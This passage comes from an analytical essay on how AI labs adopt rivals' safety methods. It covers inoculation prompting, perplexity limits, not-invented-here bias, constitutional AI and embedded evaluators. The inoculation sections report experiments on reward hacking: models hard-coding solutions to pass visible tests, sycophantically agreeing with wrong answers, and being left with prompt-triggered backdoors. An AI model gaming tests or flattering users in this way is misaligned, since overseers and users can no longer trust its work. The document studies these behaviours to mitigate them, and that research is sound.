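where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer before training. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability of a cheating answer from 1 to 50 per cent, A is log 50, or about 3.9. The instruction has then explained most of the cheating, so training has less reason to make the model a cheat in general.

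The paper also adapts the method to OLMo, an open model whose training uses DPO. Because DPO trains on pairs of answers, the instruction has to help explain why a flawed answer was preferred to the other. A lab with a similar process would need to make the same change.

Wichers and colleagues' paper *Inoculation prompting* describes the four experiments of October 2025:

| Training data | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Result |
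| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python problems with hard-coded solutions | Qwen-2-7B base | Passing only the test it can see | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambiance always had high ratings | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Using ambiance to predict the rating | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
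| Arithmetic problems in which the user is always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts that treated the user as correct reduced it, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Qwen-2-7B base | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced it more than a safety instruction added only after training |

The coding result is the most striking, because every solution in the training data cheated. The model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions.

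The researchers also looked for a quick way to choose a prompt. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. The two measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But the test didn't help with the Qwen coding model, which didn't cheat in response to any of the prompts. Small changes in wording could matter too. In the arithmetic experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". So a lab would still need to train and test a few versions.

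The method doesn't depend on Anthropic's systems. In the companion paper *Inoculation prompting*, Tan and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and repeated two of the experiments on a small Qwen model. If outside researchers can use the technique on a rival's model without seeing its weights, the rival's own staff should have little trouble using it.

### From experiments to production

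Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in its own products. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the method as a "backup mitigation for misaligned generalization". Misaligned generalization is bad behaviour that spreads from the training tasks to other situations. The company first checks its training tasks for ways to cheat, then monitors the model during training. It found and fixed many problems before training but missed some. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

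These uses answer one doubt about the October experiments, which covered only supervised fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes cite November 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that applied the method to cheating in production reinforcement learning, and a later study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against such cheating. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning with an inoculation prompt began exploring risky advice earlier. This is hard to avoid when the model is prompted for the bad behaviour and writes its own training examples.

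A lab also has to know which behavior it is inoculating against. In the comments on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, one reader suggested a general instruction to obtain reward by any means possible. A researcher replied that general instructions worked less well than specific ones. Anthropic's summary, also called *Inoculation prompting*, reports that the technique sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect.

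Researchers initially disagreed about whether a lab must sort its data before using the method. Wichers and colleagues added the same instruction to every solution in a mix of honest and cheating ones, and it worked well. A member of the other group expected much weaker results on mixed data, because a general warning had done little in an experiment where half the code was insecure.

Later work favours sorting the training examples before assigning prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues found that using one prompt on every example weakened the behaviour they wanted to keep. It also left backdoors, so prompts that didn't ask for the bad behaviour could still bring it out. Their version gives the inoculation prompt only to examples containing the bad behaviour and divides the clean examples among four other kinds of prompt, including neutral ones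 and direct instructions not to misbehave.

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that any fixed prompt used in training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so part of the apparent protection may have little to do with the instruction's meaning. Good behaviour can also become tied to the prompt and appear less often without it. They found that varying the prompt's wording reduced the problem.

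Africa and Holmes tested sorted inoculation on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After training on cheating solutions, the models hard-coded their answers to 87 to 99 per cent of new coding problems. With sorted inoculation, the rate fell to 5 to 6 per cent, but it was still 76 to 81 per cent when a user typed the instruction to cheat or something close to it. Results were worse for toxic replies, where one model's average harassment score rose from 0.088 without inoculation to 0.203 with it.

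To keep users from typing the instruction, Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token that the lab removes before release. In the test on dangerous sports advice, typing the original English prompt made one model give misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time after sorted inoculation and 0.1 per cent with the new token. Teaching the model what the token means requires about a thousand matched pairs of good and bad answers. The token version failed on sycophancy and harassment, and on one model it lost part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

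Adopting the method takes more work with each improvement, though still far less than replacing a reward model. A lab that added a sentence to its prompts in October 2025 would have lost little when better versions appeared, and it could have reused what it had learned about which prompts worked.

### Whether other labs use it

No frontier lab other than Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it uses inoculation prompting. Africa and Holmes, writing 13 months after the first papers, say that, as far as they can tell, the method is used in production, but the only production models they name are Anthropic's. Researchers making a case for the method would probably have mentioned another lab if they had known of one using it.

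This is still weak evidence that competitors have ignored the method. Customers couldn't tell whether a lab had added a sentence to a training prompt, and even Anthropic removed passages from its risk report to protect intellectual property.

The silence means that nobody can cite inoculation prompting as proof that labs quickly adopt methods that take little work to implement. If an outside evaluator found that several labs had tried it and dropped it, switching costs would be an unlikely explanation. Poor results in reinforcement learning or distrust of Anthropic's evidence would be more likely.

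### Perplexity: a yardstick tied to one lab's data

The proposal to compare models by perplexity is much harder to separate from OpenAI, which made it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. Labs would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

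To calculate perplexity, a lab gives a model text that it hasn't trained on and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. For N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent between GPT-3.5 and that model. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

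A rival can't simply adopt 0.70 as its own limit, because OpenAI measured these scores on its internal codebase, which other labs don't have. Pachocki acknowledges that developers also train on different mixtures of data, but he hopes that more openness will lead to measures that transfer between labs.

Even with the same text, labs can get different scores because they split it into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage, and lab A splits the passage into 250 tokens while lab B splits it into 200, lab A's loss per token is 200/250 = 0.8 and lab B's is 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, lab B would seem to have a model from the GPT-3.5 era, although the two models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data.

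The tokenizer may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes a concern that the published scores don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses such progress, including the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed much of the improvement between 2023 and late 2025.

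One argument for the measure is that it may still be better than counting computing power. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, notes that AI research seems to be speeding up largely because labs use computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, while perplexity should reflect any that improve pretraining.

OpenAI would have to change almost nothing if the industry adopted its metric, since it has tracked perplexity for years. A competitor would have to agree on a common test set, keep that text out of its training data, and score its older models to learn what each threshold means. Running the tests should cost little compared with training a model, but publishing the results reveals how well the lab's pretraining is going. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat such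 figures as trade secrets. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's disclosure helps its competitors.

A limit would also give labs a reason to make their models look worse. If development must stop at 0.70, a lab gains time by choosing text that is harder to predict and reporting 0.75. An outside body would have to choose the text and check the scores. But the proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a lab had met the safety milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

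According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. No other lab appears to have published a comparable series of scores.

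## Not-invented-here bias and reasonable doubt about a rival's claims

Engineers have long complained that technical teams reject good ideas because outsiders had them first. In the accounting condition, this not-invented-here bias lowers a lab's estimate of a method's benefit from g to kg. The strict definition requires that the evidence be the same. Suppose two reviewers see the same results, but one believes they came from a colleague and the other from a competitor. The second reviewer is biased if they give a lower rating for that reason alone.

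A lab seldom has equally good evidence for a competitor's results and its own. It can question its own staff, read their code and look at their failed experiments. It usually can't do this with a competitor, which also has a commercial reason to make its method look good. A lab is sensible to trust a competitor's result less for these reasons. It is biased only if it would still trust the result less after getting the same access and running the same checks.

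### Evidence from other industries

The best-known study of the bias, Katz and Allen's *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), examined 50 project teams in one laboratory at a large American corporation. A 1980 version was titled *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*. Managers rated each team's technical performance from 1 to 7. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's 345 professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work.

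| Average time members had spent on the project | Average performance (10 teams in each row) |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen smoothed the data and fitted a curve:

performance = 4.89 × X^0.27 × e^(−0.10X)

X is the team's average tenure in years. The X^0.27 part rises as colleagues learn to work together. The exponential part falls, which Katz and Allen thought might be due to not-invented-here bias. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10 = 2.7 years.

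This is only indirect evidence of bias, because Katz and Allen didn't record how teams responded to outside ideas. Among teams with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, the longer-serving ones talked less to professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32). But they also talked less among themselves, which the theory hadn't predicted. In the 12 development projects in this group, contact with outside professionals explained none of the fall in performance, while contact with other divisions of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, seemed to explain about half of it. A team that had simply become complacent could have produced the same figures.

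Later researchers treated the bias as an attitude. Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, defined it as a negative attitude towards knowledge from another field, organisation or place. According to *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019), they also identified five purposes the attitude can serve. It can protect an engineer's pride or her team's standing, express her values, spare her from revising her beliefs, or secure for her the rewards of having the idea herself. This definition is looser than the strict one, since it would include a team that dislikes outside ideas because the last three it tried had failed.

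Hannen and colleagues describe a German engineering association that posted six unsolved technical problems on behalf of its members and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Many of the proposals were feasible, but the member companies adopted none of them, and their developers insisted on finding their own solutions. This looks like bias, but without equally good proposals from colleagues for comparison, it's hard to say how much the proposals' source mattered.

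Studies of how people treat competitors' ideas disagree. *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2011) used a survey of 905 German manufacturers, 90 of which said internal resistance had delayed, cancelled or prevented innovation projects. Firms that had used knowledge from competitors were 35 per cent more likely to report such resistance, other things being equal. Knowledge from customers, suppliers or universities made no significant difference. Hussinger and Wastyn argue that employees take pride in their company, and that comparison with people who do the same job threatens that pride. But the survey didn't ask whether employees were resisting the competitor's knowledge in particular, or whether they were wrong to resist it.

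Menon, Thompson and Choi found nearly the opposite when they surveyed MBA students, as Chicago Booth's *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* describes. The more a rival inside their own company threatened them, the more the students avoided that rival's ideas. When the rival worked for another company, a greater threat made them pursue that rival's ideas more. Borrowing from a colleague can look like following and lower a person's status, whereas borrowing from a competitor looks like vigilance. If AI researchers feel the same way, someone at Google might find it easier to recommend a method from Anthropic than one from another Google team.

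A 2025 study by Hong, Venkataramani and Yang in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* may partly explain the disagreement. It found that managers are more open to an outside idea when they fear that competitors will outdo them, and less open when they fear that it won't fit their existing systems. The fear of a poor fit tended to be stronger. Some of that fear is justified because altering a training pipeline is expensive, so not all of it is bias.

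The most direct test, *Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), found no bias. Innovation managers at a large technology company rated employees' ideas from 1 to 7. Each manager saw the proposer's name, unit and location for about half of the ideas and nothing about the proposer for the rest. The average rating was 3.35 with this information and 3.29 without it. Hiding the source raised the scores of ideas from a manager's own unit by an estimated 0.03 points relative to other ideas, whereas the scores should have fallen if managers favoured their own unit.

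However, the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.47, so a modest bias is still possible. The units also belonged to one company, and the managers didn't have to choose which ideas to fund. Dahlander and colleagues suggest that bias may appear only when people have to choose.

None of these studies was done inside an AI lab, so any value of k for Google or OpenAI is a guess, and the true value could be 1.

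### Reasonable grounds for a low estimate

An unbiased lab can still expect much less from a method than the originator's results suggest. Let G be the benefit those results imply for a lab that has nothing similar. A fair estimate for a particular adopter is

g = h × u × a × G

where h is the probability that the result holds on the adopter's models, u is the share of the benefit that its existing methods don't already provide, and a is the share that its staff can actually obtain.

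The probability that a lab's published result is sound, h, can be below 1 even if everyone involved is honest, partly because labs choose what to publish. Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work. Its experiments detect eight of the 10, but they also make 5 per cent of the 90 useless ideas look successful. If the lab publishes only its successes, it will publish eight sound results and, on average, 4.5 false ones, so a reader should put h at about 0.64.

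A sound result may also not hold on a different model, as happened with SafeChain's reported gains in reasoning. And if a paper leaves out settings that matter, an adopter's first attempt may fail even though the method works.

A lab with a good method of its own has less to gain from a rival's, so its u is low. OpenAI had its own two-stage filter, so it probably had less to gain from the cheaper Constitutional Classifiers than a lab with no filter.

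The value of a depends on absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, whose 1990 paper made the term famous, argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows and is partly a by-product of doing its own research. A lab that has never trained a reward model will probably get less from a paper on improving one. It may also fail to recognise that the paper is good and so underestimate g. From outside, this mistake looks the same as bias, but teaching the staff more about reward models should correct it.

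Suppose G is $40 million, h is 0.64, u is 0.6 and a is 0.8. The fair estimate is $12.3 million. If the method's costs, less any reputational gain, are $8 million, as in the first example of the accounting condition, the lab should adopt it. A biased lab with k = 0.6 would estimate the benefit at $7.4 million and refuse. An unbiased lab whose own methods already did most of what the new one does, with u = 0.3, would also refuse, because its fair estimate would be $6.1 million. Outsiders who saw both refusals couldn't tell which lab was biased.

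Labs also don't have enough people to test every published idea. A lab might think a rival's method is worth the effort and still work on another that it expects to help more.

### Staff who carry a method with them

Hiring someone who has already used a method can raise both h and a. A paper mostly describes the version that worked, but the people who developed the method also remember which versions failed, how they had to word the instructions to raters, and what a training run looks like when it starts to go wrong.

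Several people have taken this kind of experience from one lab to another. Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell, who had both worked on RLHF at OpenAI, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method that keeps much of the RLHF process. Jan Leike later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as well, and worked on the second generation of Constitutional Classifiers.

These moves brought Anthropic people who knew RLHF well, though outsiders can't tell how much of its progress came from them and how much from published papers. Since all the moves were to Anthropic, they can't explain how constitutional AI reached Anthropic's competitors.

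New staff might also weaken the bias. Katz and Allen suggested that new members could keep a team from closing itself off to outside ideas. A researcher who used to work with the originators has less reason to think of them as outsiders. This makes it harder to tell why a lab adopts a method soon after hiring from the rival that developed it. The new employee may have supplied missing know-how or persuaded colleagues to take the method seriously.

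### How a lab could measure the bias

A blind review could separate bias from reasonable doubt. The organisers would rewrite several unpublished results that the reviewers hadn't seen in the same plain style, and attach a source to each at random: the reviewer's own lab, a competitor, a university or no source. Each reviewer would estimate how much each method would be worth in their lab's next model. k would be the average estimate under the competitor's name divided by the average under the lab's own name.

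Reviewers have good reasons to trust a colleague's result more, so every version would need to include the same code, the same list of failed runs and the same independent replication on the reviewer's own model. Otherwise the experiment would measure h as well as k. The university label would show whether reviewers distrust all outsiders or only competitors. Some reviewers should also have to pick two or three methods to fund, in case Dahlander and colleagues are right that bias appears only when people have to choose.

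The experiment would need quite a lot of reviews. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference needs about

16 × 1.5² / 0.5² = 144

ratings under each label. Each reviewer would probably have to rate several results, which would raise the number needed somewhat, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

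A cheaper option is to measure the attitude directly. Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017) developed explicit and implicit measures of it in *Assessing the not‐invented‐here syndrome*. But someone who dislikes outside ideas might still judge a particular method fairly, so a lab would learn less about its decisions this way.

### How constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI is a good case study of these forces because three of Anthropic's competitors have described methods close to it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts people had written to provoke bad behaviour.

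In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that the plan invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan. They can repeat these steps, drawing a random principle from the constitution each time. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.

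In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits one of the constitution's principles. The researchers train a reward model on these judgments of harmlessness and on human ratings of helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

A competitor had good reasons to be interested in Constitutional AI. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harm with about 10 principles. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. Anthropic also published its principles and many of its prompts online, so missing details were less of an obstacle than usual.

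Other labs also had good reason for doubt. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this change in goal rather than from using a model as the judge.

A lab with small models had more reason to hesitate. Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were better at identifying harm, and they got their main results from models with 52 billion parameters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that constitutional AI makes models less helpful. It adds that in smaller models the synthetic data can cause model collapse (a severe loss of quality from training on machine-written text), and cites results with Llama 3-8B.

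### What competitors did with it

In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested the part of Anthropic's claim that was most open to doubt. They compared human feedback with AI feedback for summarising text, and found that people liked the results about equally. They left out the critique and revision stage, but credited Anthropic with the idea and kept its name for it, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A sceptical but unbiased lab would behave this way, although a research paper doesn't establish what Google puts in its products. The Gemini report, with its "loosely inspired" procedure, is better evidence of that.

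DeepSeek also credited Anthropic but kept less of the method's original purpose. Bai and colleagues had used AI feedback only for harmlessness, while DeepSeek used V3's votes to judge the quality of answers in general.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, differs more. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in a prompt and has a model reason about the policy before answering. Another model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. After that, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, again with a judge that is given the policy.

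OpenAI's "Deliberative Alignment" explains how its method differs from constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce training data, but doesn't set out to teach the finished model their text. Deliberative alignment does, and it also trains the model to reason about the principles while answering a user.

Written principles have since spread beyond the leading labs. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model to principles based on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles, so a lab that had copied the 2022 version exactly would now be using an old version.

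### Whether the different names show bias

Google and DeepSeek neither ignored Anthropic's work nor spent money reinventing it without improving it, as a biased lab probably would have. Google's paper on AI feedback came out about nine months after Anthropic's, which is quick for a project that involved training and comparing several models.

Both companies changed the principles, as Anthropic had recommended, so the changes are not a sign of bias either. Bai and colleagues say they chose the original principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and recommend adapting them to a model's use and location.

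The name "deliberative alignment" is harder to interpret. OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid a term that customers associate with Anthropic, so branding may have played a part. But the method contains a step that Anthropic's lacked, which would justify a new name even if the two companies weren't competitors. OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented the whole method independently, because its researchers knew Anthropic's paper well enough to compare the two methods. They may still have reached the new step on their own, since OpenAI already had written policies and a model that reasoned before answering. Most likely, OpenAI developed a familiar idea further and named the new part.

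These cases probably make labs look more open-minded than they are. The researchers who write papers and cite competitors may not be the people who decide what goes into a product. A lab that rejected constitutional AI because it came from Anthropic would also have no reason to say so, and outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a lab that tried the method and found it didn't work.

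## Reputation: what adopting a rival's method signals

Outsiders can't see most of how a lab trains and tests its models, so they judge how careful it is partly by the safety methods it visibly uses. A lab may therefore adopt a competitor's method to improve its reputation with recruits, customers or governments. This reputational gain is r in the accounting condition. But r can be negative, because copying a rival may look like an admission that the rival was ahead.

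### When a method shows that a lab is careful

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the degree taught nothing useful. Able people need less effort to earn a degree. If the extra pay makes up for that effort, but not for the greater effort others would need, only able people will study for one. An action that works like this is a costly signal.

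Suppose that appearing careful is worth $70 million to a lab, and that a safety method costs a careful lab $40 million and a careless one $100 million. The careful lab gains 30 by adopting it and the careless lab would lose 30. Only the careful lab adopts, so observers are right to reward it. This works whenever

cost to a careful lab < reward < cost to a careless lab

If the costs fall to 10 and 25, both labs adopt the method. Observers who thought that half of all labs were careful would still give an adopter only a 50 per cent chance of being careful. If every careful lab but only one careless lab in five had adopted it, the chance would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. So a method cheap enough for everyone spreads easily, but observers learn little about a lab from its adoption, though they may learn that a lab which refuses has something wrong with it. The public may still benefit,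 since a watermark helps people recognise a generated picture even if the lab that added it is careless about everything else.

A method is a useful signal only if its cost differs between careful and careless labs, however high that cost is. Running a filter costs a careless lab about as much as a careful lab with the same traffic. If the filter costs each of them 60, both adopt it for the reward of 70, and if it costs each of them 80, neither does. Costs are most likely to differ when the method exposes what a lab has been doing.

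Outside evaluators could do this. Suppose that hosting them costs any lab 30, including the risk that they leak its secrets, and that a damaging public finding costs it another 100. If the evaluators have a 10 per cent chance of making such a finding at the careful lab and a 70 per cent chance at the careless one, the expected costs are

careful lab: 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 40

careless lab: 30 + 0.7 × 100 = 100

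which are the costs in the original example. Now let each lab choose which staff and files the evaluators see. If this cuts the chance of a damaging finding at the careless lab to 30 per cent, its expected cost falls to 60, and it can invite the evaluators in and still come out 10 ahead. Observers who know about the restrictions should give less credit for the evaluation, but many of them will only have seen the announcement.

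### What each audience can check

The people whose opinion matters to a lab differ in how much they can find out:

| Audience | What it can give or withhold | What it can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits | Their skills | Public documents and the accounts of current and former staff, then much more after joining |
| Customers | Revenue | How the product behaves, including its refusals and watermarks, but not how the lab trained it |
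| Regulators and courts | Permission, penalties and the strictness of future rules | Whatever the law lets them demand, including internal records |
| Investors | Capital | Accounts and prospectuses, in which false statements can have legal consequences |
| The press | Praise and criticism | Announcements, plus whatever insiders are willing to pass on |

Inoculation prompting changes only a lab's training prompts, so almost no outsiders can see it. A lab that uses it gets no credit unless it says so, and then most people have to take its word. A lab that cares mainly about reputation will therefore prefer methods that outsiders can see, whether or not they prevent the most harm.

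Few people could judge a technical argument that a model is safe, even with full access. Most would have to rely on someone else's judgement, which is one reason labs have begun to invite outside evaluators.

### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on r being large enough to change what its competitors do. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes the race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and "using market-like forces" to spread them. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, X, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, other companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates do this.

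Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions, which he thinks is why people underestimate it. He thinks it works best for the leading company but that others can still use it.

Amodei is an interested party. He runs the company whose existence the strategy is meant to justify, and the more people believe him, the easier it should be for Anthropic to hire. He doesn't give an example of X, name a company that responded or say how many candidates were involved. A company could also become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it. The evidence is one-sided too, since he asks people why they chose Anthropic but includes nothing from people who turned it down.

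The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. Suppose a rival loses 10 candidates a year to Anthropic, all of whom cite X, and each loss costs it $2 million. Adopting X for $15 million a year looks worthwhile because it should save $20 million. But if only five of the candidates really chose Anthropic because of X, the rival saves $10 million and ends up $5 million worse off. If X is a good practice, the mistake might benefit everyone else, and Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good. But the same process could spread a practice that was merely fashionable.

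His larger objection is that the strategy also encourages a race towards superintelligence, and this would hold even if every candidate were sincere. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can push others to improve, which weakens the case for staying in front.

Some independent evidence suggests that safety affects where people work. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said publicly that safety had come second to new products, and he joined Anthropic soon afterwards. But he is a safety researcher, so he probably cares more about safety than most engineers do. A reputation for safety also doesn't always keep staff. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September with a dire warning about the threat from AI.

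The evidence on sales is weaker still. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) refers to "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology after a series of security failures, but gives no figures, and people can keep using a product they disapprove of. Any effect on sales probably comes mainly from harms customers notice themselves.

A lab could test Amodei's claim by hiring an outside firm to ask everyone who declined its offers why, and to keep their answers anonymous. If the rival's safety method mattered to candidates, they should cite it even when no future employer had asked them to, and more of them should accept offers after the lab adopted it.

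### The cost of following a rival

A lab that adopts a competitor's method looks more careful, but it may also strengthen the competitor's claim to be the industry's leader on safety. To separate the two effects, write

r = v − f

where v is the value of looking more careful and f is the cost of seeming to follow. If v is 12 and f is 5, the lab's reputational gain is 7. If the originator competes for the same recruits and government contracts, f might be 15, and the lab's reputation would suffer on balance. Had the same method come from a university, f would be close to zero.

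A lab can reduce f by connecting the practice to something other than its rival. OpenAI came to present embedded evaluators this way, but it began with an open concession to Anthropic. When Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, he wrote "I agree with Dario", according to Hindustan Times.

Two months later OpenAI presented its programme differently. The announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to a White House agreement and to its own "years of work with third party evaluators". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4, more than three years before Anthropic's commitment. But testing a model before release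 requires much less access than working inside the company that is training it.

A common standard would also let a lab adopt a competitor's method without admitting that the competitor was right, because the lab would be following a standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, perhaps an industry organisation with federal oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been discussing safety with other labs, including Google and Anthropic, since then.

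Adoption can also help a rival's case for regulation. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. If OpenAI hosts them voluntarily, supporters of such a law can tell legislators that at least two companies have managed it. A lab that opposes the law therefore has a reason not to host evaluators, even if they would be little burden.

### Whether safety proposals protect incumbents

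Critics of the large labs say that safety rules protect established companies. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. The established lab might support the rule because it keeps newcomers out. A competitor that believes this will treat the lab's safety proposals as commercial strategy and may be slower to copy them.

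Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. He replies that Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit. The details of his later proposals are better evidence than his word. thezvi reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would more likely ask for a single weak law and immunity from lawsuits.

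The effect on competition also depends on which labs a rule covers. A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models would slow the leaders and let others catch up. A requirement to host evaluators before training any large model would be harder on newcomers, especially if the few qualified evaluators were already busy at the big labs. Critics who say a particular rule does nothing for safety may be wrong even if they are right about who benefits from it.

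### Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. ABC News reports that the teams would also have offices, access badges and company laptops.

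Altman promised that day to "do the same," according to thezvi. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later in September. The one-page accord listed independent evaluation as one of four measures but did not specify how to carry it out.

The labs then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked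 with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

Both labs feared that embedded evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. With most safety methods, a lab loses less business if its rivals use them too. But if two labs embed staff from the same evaluator, each has to worry about what those people might tell the other. One proposal was to stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but labs would then have to compete for a small number of qualified people.

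On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worried about sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work for other labs. Anthropic said it would generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what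 the embedded team is doing.

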